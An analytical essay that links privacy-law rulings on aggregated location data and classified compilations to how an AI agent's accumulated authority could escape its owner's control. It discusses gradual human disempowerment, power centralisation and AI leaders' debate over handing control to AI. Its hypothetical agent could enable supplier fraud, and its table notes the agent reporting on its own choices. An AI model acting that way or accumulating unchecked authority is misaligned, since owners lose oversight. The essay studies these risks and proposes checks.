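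The Court held that obtaining seven days of such records was a search, because people reasonably expect privacy "in the whole of their physical movements". It left open whether police could obtain records for a shorter period without a warrant. Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissenting, called the six-day allowance arbitrary. The Court had not explained why the seventh day mattered, though perhaps it didn't need to, since it was deciding only the case before it.

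Matthew Tokson's 2022 study examined how lower courts responded to *Carpenter*, using 857 federal and state judgments that had cited it by the end of March 2021. Three factors best explained the results: how revealing the data was, how much of it the police had obtained, and whether people's devices had disclosed it automatically. Judges therefore weighed the quantity of data alongside other factors and didn't decide cases simply by the number of days it covered.

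In 2020 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that police had not conducted a search by using four licence-plate cameras on two bridges to Cape Cod, but said that using enough cameras in enough places would be a search. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against Baltimore's police, whose planes had photographed most of the city for up to twelve hours a day. People appeared only as dots, but the police kept the pictures for 45 days and could identify a person from a dot's movements.

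### Two hours near a credit union

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Cameras showed him apparently talking on a phone, but police had no suspect. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones that were inside a chosen area at a chosen time. Google was then storing location data for more than 500 million users through a service called Location History. The service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres, and could show which floor of a building the phone was on.

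The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, describes what Google gave the police:

- an hour of data, without names, on the 19 users whose phones had been within 150 metres of the credit union;
- two hours of movements, inside and outside that circle, for nine of them;
- the names of three, including Okello Chatrie, whom a grand jury then charged with the robbery.

| Case | Data | Amount | Approximate readings |
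|---|---|---|---|
| *Jones* (2012) | GPS tracker on a car | 28 days | one every seven seconds of driving |
| *Carpenter* (2018) | phone-mast records | 7 days | 700 |
| *Chatrie* (2026) | Location History | 2 hours | 60 |

The government argued that two hours reveals too little to count as a search. It said that even a stop at a doctor's office doesn't show why the person went. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, replied that a single trip to a psychiatrist or a criminal defence lawyer is private enough to make it a search. Police could also choose the two hours of a political rally and see who came.

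She then rejected any threshold. The Court had never understood the Fourth Amendment to apply only once an intrusion "goes too far", a phrase she took from the law on when a regulation burdens property so heavily that the government must pay the owner. An officer who opens someone's front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the home. In *Katz*, the police had recorded just 18 minutes of calls. An officer has to know before starting whether an action is a search, so the answer can't depend on what the officer finds.

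A footnote raises some of the same problems as Kerr's article. If obtaining six hours of data didn't count as a search, an officer might ask for the data from 6 a.m. to noon and then from 12:30 to 6:30 p.m., and state and federal investigators might each claim their own six hours. The majority avoided these questions by adopting the kind of rule Kerr had recommended, under which police conduct a search whenever they obtain this location data, whatever the amount.

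Glimpsing a rug through a front door is a search because homes are already protected. The comparison shows that collecting even a small amount of information is a search if the category is protected, but it doesn't show that phone location belongs in such a category. For that, Kagan relied on *Carpenter* and on the fact that police choose their two hours from a database of everyone's movements. Restricting police to a short extract does little to limit their power when they can look back and pick the hours they want.

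The ruling left the lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid, among other questions. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have held that it wasn't, because it let officers choose whose data to examine more closely. The officers had at first asked for more data on all 19 users, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Chatrie may gain nothing from his victory, since courts can admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a faulty warrant.

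### The case for keeping a limit

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that the police had conducted a search but disagreed with the majority's reasons. He asked why tracking Chatrie's phone for an hour or two invades his privacy when an officer could have followed him for as long without a warrant. One answer is that an officer has to decide in advance whom to follow and can't go back to follow someone's movements from last month. Gorsuch preferred to treat the records as Chatrie's property because Chatrie could edit and delete them. Under that approach, too, the amount collected is irrelevant.

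Alito, whose opinion in *Jones* had distinguished brief from long tracking, dissented. He wrote that two hours was "surely" too short to give a full record of someone's life. He also argued that the circle centred on a public place, and that users had to switch Location History on, whereas nobody can use a phone without connecting to a mast. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined this part of his opinion. The majority answered that the circle also took in a church, that the two-hour records showed trips to homes, a school and a hospital, and that Google had pressed users to turn the service on without saying how closely it would track them.

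Alito accepted that limits on duration create awkward borderline cases, but thought the majority had only moved the problem elsewhere. He asked why two hours of location data needs a warrant when years of bank records, which can reveal someone's doctors, churches and politics, do not. He asked the same about Amazon purchases and Venmo payments. Under the older third-party doctrine, which the majority left in place for banks, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they hand to a company.

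This seems to be the dissent's best point. Under category protection, an officer knows what to do about phone locations, but there is no method for deciding what else belongs in the category. The majority's reasons, that the data is revealing and that people can hardly avoid producing it, are matters of degree. A judge who applies them to bank cards will have to decide how revealing the data must be to qualify.

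### What is left of the mosaic theory

Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, a law firm's commentary, suggests that the decision may end the mosaic theory in practice. If collecting two hours of data is already a search, courts don't need to ask whether two days is too much. This is right for location data from phones, which is a wide category. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), it will probably include location records kept by apps such as Starbucks's. Google moved Location History onto users' phones in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants.

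On another reading, the total amount of data collected still matters when courts decide what to protect. Solove (TeachPrivacy blog, 2026) agrees that length is no longer decisive, but lists an "exhaustive chronicle" of someone's life as a feature that can take data outside the third-party doctrine. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* similarly treats the ruling as a modest extension of *Carpenter*, and notes that it doesn't settle whether the government may buy such records from data brokers.

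The second reading has more support outside phone data. One photograph of a number plate on a public road is an ordinary observation, and it would take many to show where a driver lives and worships. NACDL, the association of American criminal defence lawyers, argues that plate records can reveal all of a person's movements, as the phone records in Carpenter did. The Record's *License plate cameras may be next target* reports that some scholars expect the decision to affect such cameras.

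Earlier rulings went the other way. In *Schmidt v Norfolk* (2026), decided five months before *Chatrie*, a federal trial court ruled against drivers who had sued the Virginia city over its plate-reader network. *D.C.Cir.: Pole camera not governed by mosaic theory* reports that in 2025 the court that started the theory declined to apply it to a camera watching a suspect's home. Even so, that court observed that the Supreme Court continues to treat combining data as a distinct problem.

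Both interpretations can be correct because *Chatrie* changed which amount of data matters. The majority looked mostly at how much the police could have taken, rather than how much they had taken, as the justices did in *Jones*, so sixty readings were enough because the database held so many more.

### A rule that looks for a new fact

The US government has a different test for its own secrets. Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009, sets the rules for classified information. Section 1.7(e) lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if the compilation reveals an association or relationship that is sensitive enough to classify and that the individual items do not already reveal.

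Officials can classify a collection of public information, of any size, only if it reveals something that its items don't reveal separately. For example, one public notice might give the week in which a naval base will receive extra frozen food, and another might name a ship whose crew can't take leave that week. Together they suggest when the ship will sail, so officials could classify the pair. Ten thousand notices about office furniture would stay public if they revealed nothing more as a group. A rap sheet would probably fail the test, since it mainly makes facts easier to find.

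Judge Ginsburg's example of the gynaecologist and the baby shop fits this rule better than it fits a 28-day limit. But the rule depends on someone noticing the association, and it is easy to abuse. The legal scholar David Pozen warned in 2005 that agencies can withhold almost any document by saying that an enemy might combine it with other information. Judges can't easily disprove this, because they don't know what the enemy already has. Requiring officials to name the new fact, at least to a judge, would make the claim easier to check.

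### Where a count of grants would draw the line

An AI agent's owner could use any of these rules to judge whether the agent has accumulated too much authority, by setting a threshold, protecting a whole category of decisions, or checking whether the accumulation has created a new power. The judges and officials who made the rules weren't thinking of AI agents.

Suppose the catering firm's owner reviews the whole arrangement whenever an agent receives its fifth grant. This would work only by luck, because the fifth grant let the agent add suppliers and so made the fraud possible. A review at the sixth grant would have been too late, and if the owner had started by letting the agent pay invoices and add suppliers, the fraud would have been possible from the second grant. The owner would also face Kerr's counting problems, since a single grant to "deal with suppliers" could cover answering,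 adding and paying them.

A threshold suits a gradual loss of control better, but it raises the heap paradox, usually credited to the ancient Greek philosopher Eubulides. One grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap. It seems to follow that no amount of sand is a heap.

An owner who makes two hundred small decisions a month is in control of them. If the owner hands them over one at a time, it is hard to name the handover that ends that control. But if no single handover ends it, the owner is still in control after handing over all two hundred, which is absurd.

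Some philosophers, notably Timothy Williamson, think there is an exact boundary that nobody can know. Others think control comes in degrees. On their view, if each handover reduces the owner's control by half a percentage point, the claim that one more makes no difference is 99.5% true every time. An owner who relies on that claim can be nearly right at each step and still have no control left after two hundred handovers.

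The owner can set a limit without settling the philosophical question of where "too much" begins. A fixed voting age is useful because everyone knows it beforehand, even though no one believes that people's judgment changes on their eighteenth birthday. Similarly, an owner could decide to keep making at least fifty of the two hundred decisions personally. The exact number is arbitrary, but there is good reason to choose one before the handovers begin, because each later handover will look too small to refuse.

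The paradox doesn't affect the supplier fraud. There the fifth grant did make the difference, given the fourth.

### What it costs to reserve a whole kind of decision

The owner could instead follow *Chatrie* and require approval for every decision of a certain kind, whatever its size. If the agent may never pay anyone without approval, the $480 bill goes to the owner along with the $5,000 ones. The rule is easy to state, and no one can get around it by splitting a large payment into small ones.

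It also gives up much of the benefit of having an agent. If the firm gets forty invoices a month and each takes three minutes to check, the owner spends two hours a month on them. Reserving only the choice of new suppliers would take twenty minutes a month, assuming two applications at ten minutes each, and would have stopped the same fraud. If hiring were protected, the owner would have to read every job application, which may be worth the time because a mistake would hurt someone else. Protecting all contact with suppliers would nearly cancel the third grant.

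A narrower rule could reserve only messages that commit the firm to something, but someone would have to decide whether "that price should be fine" is a commitment. If the agent decides, it sets the limits of its own authority. Alito's complaint about bank records applies here too, because a category removes the need to count, but someone still has to decide what belongs in it.

Reserving decisions also protects the owner only if the owner thinks about them. The law has the same weakness, because when a court calls something a search, police usually have to ask a judge for approval. TeachPrivacy cites a study in which judges eventually approved 98% of warrant applications, with a median review time of three minutes. Most of the applications may have been sound, and police who expect a review may prepare better ones. But an owner who reserves forty payments a month may approve them as automatically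 as users of coding agents do.

### Looking for a new power

The rule on classified compilations suggests asking, before each new grant of authority, what the agent could do by combining it with earlier grants that neither the new grant nor the earlier ones would allow on their own.

| New grant | What it allows in combination with earlier grants |
|---|---|
| 1. Sort the mail | nothing yet |
| 2. Keep the calendar | refuse a meeting before the owner has read the request |
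| 3. Answer suppliers | settle a complaint that the owner never sees |
| 4. Pay invoices under $500 | agree to a higher price and then pay it |
| 5. Add suppliers | pay a company the owner never chose |
| 6. Rank applicants | delay an applicant's complaint about the ranking |
| 7. Write the monthly report | describe the results of its own choices |

Almost every grant adds something, so an owner who objected to anything new would object to too much. The executive order also requires that the new fact be sensitive. An owner could likewise ignore the refused meeting, which is easy to rearrange, and act on the last three rows. For these, the owner can confirm new suppliers, receive applicants' complaints unsorted, and compare the report with the accounts. These remedies are easy and leave most of the agent's work unchanged.

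This finds the supplier fraud as soon as it becomes possible, regardless of how many grants came before or how the owner divided them. But it depends on the owner's imagination, because an owner who has never heard of fake invoices may leave the fifth row blank. The owner also has to fill in the table again after each model upgrade.

The test doesn't detect the owner's gradual loss of practice at making decisions. If the agent already chooses the flour and starts choosing the butter too, the power it gains is too small to record in the table. But the owner now makes one fewer decision, and only a count of the owner's remaining decisions would show how few are left.

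## Who holds the total and whether it can be taken back

Counting the decisions that the catering firm's owner still makes doesn't show whether one agent now makes the rest or several agents from different companies share them. It also doesn't show whether the owner could take those decisions back.

Aggregated personal data usually has an identifiable holder, such as a data broker or the FBI, and nobody can reliably recall the copies. Accumulated AI authority may have no single holder, which makes it harder to deal with, but a principal can withdraw a grant of authority, which should make it easier.

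### A government that joins up its own files

On 20 March 2025 President Donald Trump ordered US federal agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data with one another. In Executive Order 14243 he gave waste and fraud as the reason, and also demanded "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money. Many of the barriers were deliberate. Congress resisted a plan for a national data centre in the 1960s, and the Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids an agency to share someone's record without their consent, though it has a dozen exceptions.

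In April 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed to help Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) find people. ICE later requested addresses for 1.28 million people, and the IRS supplied them for about 47,000. For decades the IRS had encouraged immigrants without legal status to pay tax and told them their returns were confidential. An officer can use an address joined to an immigration file to find someone, even though the address alone is hardly secret. In May a federal judge refused to block the agreement, before ICE had received any addresses. In November another judge halted the sharing after finding that the IRS had broken the law on tax records.

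The government also linked SAVE, a system for checking immigration status, to Social Security records so that states could check the citizenship of everyone on a voter list at once.

Joining files can do a lot of good. An agency that can see death records, for instance, can stop paying benefits to the dead. Critics can also sue a known holder. The groups that went to court over the addresses could name the IRS as the defendant, and the judge could order it to stop.

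### When many agents amount to one

Suppose the catering firm's owner had given the seven grants to seven agents from seven companies. The supplier fraud would still have worked, because the agent that pays invoices relies on a list that another agent keeps. This is true even if neither agent has any information about the other. Dividing grants among companies does little good if one agent acts on whatever another produces.

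Agents that never exchange anything can still behave like a single agent if they run on the same model, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture. Suppose a good cook applies to five caterers, each of which wrongly rejects 30% of good cooks. If the caterers make their mistakes independently, the chance that all five reject this cook is 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 410. If they all use one model that always gives the same answer, the chance is 30%. The caterers make the same number of mistakes on average either way, but with a shared model all the mistakes fall on the same cooks.

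Employers can also be worse off when they share an algorithm. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that two firms competing for applicants may each do best to adopt a more accurate ranking algorithm, whatever the other does, yet hire worse people overall than if both had kept using their own less accurate judgment. When the firms share a ranking, the one that chooses second can only take the next name on the list. If it used its own judgment, it might find someone the algorithm underrated.

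Buying from different companies only partly solves this. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

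With a shared model, nobody chose to reject the cook five times, but a provider can deliberately change what its model does everywhere. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its hundreds of millions of users, and withdrew it within days after complaints. A single provider makes accumulated authority more dangerous, but also easier to correct if the provider is willing.

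Many experts worry about this kind of concentration. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks over the next five years, and they rated power centralisation among the five most severe. On average, they put its chance of causing a catastrophe above 10%, even with practical precautions. These estimates are opinions rather than measured frequencies, and "catastrophe" covered harms as different as a million deaths and a $100 billion loss.

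### A total that nobody holds

People can also lose control without anyone else gaining it. Chin and colleagues argue that disruption by AI is enough to cause this. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how it could happen to a whole society, even without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or an AI system trying to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that the economy, culture and the state mostly serve people fairly well. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also can't run without human work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence does more for people than deliberate steering does, and that we overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it.

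Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and for over a century around 60% of output has gone to pay for labour. Firms sell coffee because people want it and have wages to buy it with. If AI does the work, most of those wages disappear, and unless governments redistribute the gains, people's wishes have less effect on what firms produce. Firms and workers also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which speeds up the replacement.

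Culture has depended on people to carry its ideas and customs. A harmful ideology could spread, but a community that took it too far tended to fail, and the ideology lost its followers. AI systems that write and recommend things to one another could keep ideas alive that are bad for people. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody persona called Sydney. Users posted its outbursts online, the posts ended up in training data, and other companies' models could later adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting.

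States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that wanted skilled workers and a motivated army had good reason to build schools and extend the vote. Governments funded by oil need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies could become less responsive too. Soldiers and police can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and a state with automated forces might not face that risk.

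Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections that let these systems check one another, as when governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, can also spread the damage. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to influence both laws and attitudes. A remedy in one system can also cause harm in another. If the state supports everyone whom AI puts out of work, people lose the influence they had as taxpayers, and the state gains economic power over them.

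A toy calculation shows how much these connections matter. If human influence over each of the three systems starts at 100 points and falls by 2 points a year, it runs out after 50 years. If losses spread, so that each year each system also loses a tenth of the average number of points the other two have lost so far, influence runs out in the 19th year. But if people respond to losses in one system by defending the others, so that the yearly loss shrinks by that tenth instead, the decline slows and no score ever falls below 80.

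So the conclusion depends heavily on whether trouble in one system usually spreads or provokes a defence. Tobacco is an example of both, because governments eventually restricted smoking. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that those governments still needed healthy workers and taxpayers. They also point out that each AI system may do exactly what its owner asked while society drifts away from what people want. Someone who inspected the AI systems one at a time would then find nothing wrong.

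### Whether a weaker group has to be worse off

Groups have lost relative power before and still done well. As industry grew, Europe's aristocrats lost most of their political influence, but many lived more comfortably than their ancestors had. Similarly, in an economy run largely by AI, people might live off property and investments, as many retired people do now.

Suppose people own 90% of all wealth and AI systems own the rest. If people's wealth grows by 3% a year and the AI systems' by 5%, the human share falls to about 16% after 200 years, though people are nearly 370 times richer. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and accept that it could look like great prosperity. They would still count it as an enormous loss, because people could no longer direct the economy towards their own ends.

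They also describe absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. In the example, total wealth grows about 2,060 times. If the price of land rises equally fast, people who are 370 times richer can afford less than a fifth of the land they could before.

Property also protects its owners only while somebody enforces the law. Many British aristocrats kept their estates, but Russia's lost theirs after 1917. Defenders of the optimistic view can reply that each of us is already far weaker than everyone else combined, yet most of us live safely because of the law. That is true, but the police and judges who uphold the law also need its protection. The main dispute seems to be whether the law would hold up as well without such people enforcing it.

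*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that these scenarios still depend on misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims people don't want it to have, and that they are much less worrying than AI that actively seeks power. An adviser that really served its owner would presumably warn about a bad trend, but the warning helps only if the owner can act on it without losing too much.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technical progress. That assumption was easier to doubt in January 2025, when Kulveit and colleagues wrote theirs, than it is now.

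### False files that nobody sent

The catering firm's agent could hold its seven grants for years without misusing them. American courts are reluctant to say that anyone is harmed in such a case. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the case about people falsely marked as possible terrorists or drug traffickers, the class had 8,185 members. Over seven months, TransUnion had sent misleading reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses, and the Supreme Court let those people sue for damages. By five votes to four, it refused to let the other 6,332 do so over their false files, which Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared to an insulting letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer.

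Justice Elena Kagan objected in dissent that the risk of TransUnion selling these reports was hardly speculative, because selling credit reports was its business. The company had sent out 23% of the false files in seven months. At that rate, if each file was equally likely to be sent, about nine in ten would have been sent within five years.

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to think the 6,332 people had already lost something. In *Republicanism* (1997), which revives an idea of liberty from ancient Rome, he defines freedom as the absence of domination. One person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's choices at will, even if he never does. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes all his life, but only because the master lets him, so he has good reason to flatter the master and watch his moods.

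Some critics think power matters only to the extent that its holder is likely to use it. Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that nobody could ever be free by Pettit's standard, because enough of our neighbours acting together could overpower any of us. Pettit usually answers that only an agent, such as a person or an organised group, can dominate, which rules out neighbours who haven't organised. This makes the standard easier to meet, but it also means that the gradual loss of human influence Kulveit and colleagues describe wouldn't count as domination, however far it went.

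Pettit's view, like Solove's comparison with Kafka, fits the catering firm's job applicants better than its owner. The applicants are at the agent's mercy even if every ranking so far has been fair, while the owner can dismiss the agent, if that is a realistic option. The owner may be more exposed to the agent's provider, which can change the model or raise the price.

The *TransUnion* ruling is also more compatible with concerns about unused power than it first appears. The Court was deciding who could claim damages for past events, and it accepted that a serious and imminent risk can justify a court order to prevent future harm. An owner deciding whether to leave a grant in place is also trying to prevent future harm. Suppose there is a 2% annual chance that someone exploits the agent's power to add and pay suppliers, at a cost of $20,000, for an average loss of $400 a year. Confirming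 new suppliers personally takes about four hours a year, so it is worthwhile if the owner values an hour at less than $100. The owner can decide this without settling whether an unused power is already a harm.

### Why a grant can be hard to take back

An owner who thinks a grant of authority to an AI agent is too risky can withdraw it in a minute. Withdrawal doesn't undo what the agent has already paid or signed, but it stops the agent from doing more. Disclosed data can't be withdrawn in the same way. A court can stop the IRS from sending more addresses to ICE, but it can't make an officer forget an address already sent.

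The owner's ability to withdraw authority is probably the best reason to worry less about authority than about data, as long as the owner can manage without the agent. Sienicki and Sienicki treat human disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and any realistic means of restoring it. An owner who has forgotten how to do the work, or whose competitors all use agents, may have the right to withdraw a grant but no practical way to do it.

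The best-known recent evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Because they were in a trial, they still did some examinations without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared the examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done in the three months after.

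| Period | AI used in the examination | Examinations | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | no | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | no | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | yes | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection in examinations without AI fell by six percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI help become less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

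The study can't prove this, because it compared two periods rather than randomly chosen groups of doctors with and without AI. Anything else that changed between the periods could explain the fall. For example, the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Detection with AI was also lower than detection before AI arrived. That gap is small enough to be chance, but it may mean that something besides lost skill was lowering detection. Three months is a short time for an expert to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have become less attentive, which should be easier to reverse.

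The catering firm's owner could check for this problem by pausing the agent for a week every few months. The owner would find out which tasks had become difficult and get some practice at them. It is also much better to discover this in a spare week than during a dispute with the agent's provider.

Practice doesn't help if the owner can't afford to work without the agent. Suppose a catered meal used to cost $95 to provide and sold for $100. Agents cut the cost to $89, and competition then brings the price down to $94, so caterers still earn $5 a meal. Any owner is still free to withdraw every grant and go back to working by hand, but one who does so alone has costs of $95 again and loses $1 on every meal. If all the caterers went back together, the price could return to $100 and none would lose money, though their customers would pay more.

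Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure across the economy, where firms that insist on close human oversight will lose out to firms that don't. Sharma and colleagues think people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. Those teams may win because they are faster or more capable, even if their work expresses human values less well. AI developers also face competitive pressure. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated the severity of competition between developers and between states at 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest score.

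In government, people could keep the right to take authority back long after they had lost the ability to use it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a cycle in which officials see human judgment as slow and expensive, so they bypass it. People then get less practice and their judgment gets worse, which makes bypassing it look more sensible. They keep the vote and their formal powers, but eventually lack the expertise and standing to contest what AI decides. The paper is an argument about the future and doesn't measure how fast this happens. A legislature could interrupt the cycle by paying to keep human experts in practice.

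### AI leaders argue about handing over decisions

In November 2026 the heads of AI companies argued in public about how much authority people should give to AI that surpasses them. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters give the example of self-driving cars, arguing that it makes sense for people to drive much less once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that in "life-critical" cases "we really want to turn it over". He also said that in many other cases people would want to stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions.

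The writer Scott Alexander goes much further in an essay quoted in Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026). If people were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned, he writes, "I'd rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish that an AI was fully aligned, and asks when most of humanity would have agreed to let it choose.

Other leaders disagreed. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," wrote Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta. Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Altman's colleague Dean Ball thinks many people in the industry expect AI to take control but don't want it to. Ball told an audience at Harvard that the idea is a consensus "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball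 Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that gains in efficiency or security would never justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". As Constantin reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026), Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of letting it complete whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He would accept limits on how independently AI builds the next AI systems.

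Castro (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei's warning resembles Altman's position. Altman had also called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products as everyone else.

Observers disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he didn't address his earlier remarks. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) considers it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements.

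Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks works better for one grant of authority than for many. Planning a city's bus routes, assessing its benefit claims and drafting its budget are all tasks. A city that lets AI complete all of them, and approves the results without much thought, has handed over a good deal of its government without deciding to. The statements by Wang and Altman have the same weakness, since opposing a handover of society doesn't settle how many smaller handovers would amount to one.

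People might also find it hard to take back the decision to rely on self-driving cars. A country could ban the cars in a day if they turned out to have a serious fault. But if most people under forty had never learned to drive, it would have to either accept the fault or have far too few drivers. It could keep the option open by training enough drivers for ambulances and food deliveries, but the expense would look wasteful in every year without a fault.

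Mowshowitz doubts that any such precaution would work with superintelligent AI. He thinks the proposed ways of keeping people in charge of it would either fail or lead to something worse, and the only acceptable alternative he knows of to handing over control is not to build it.
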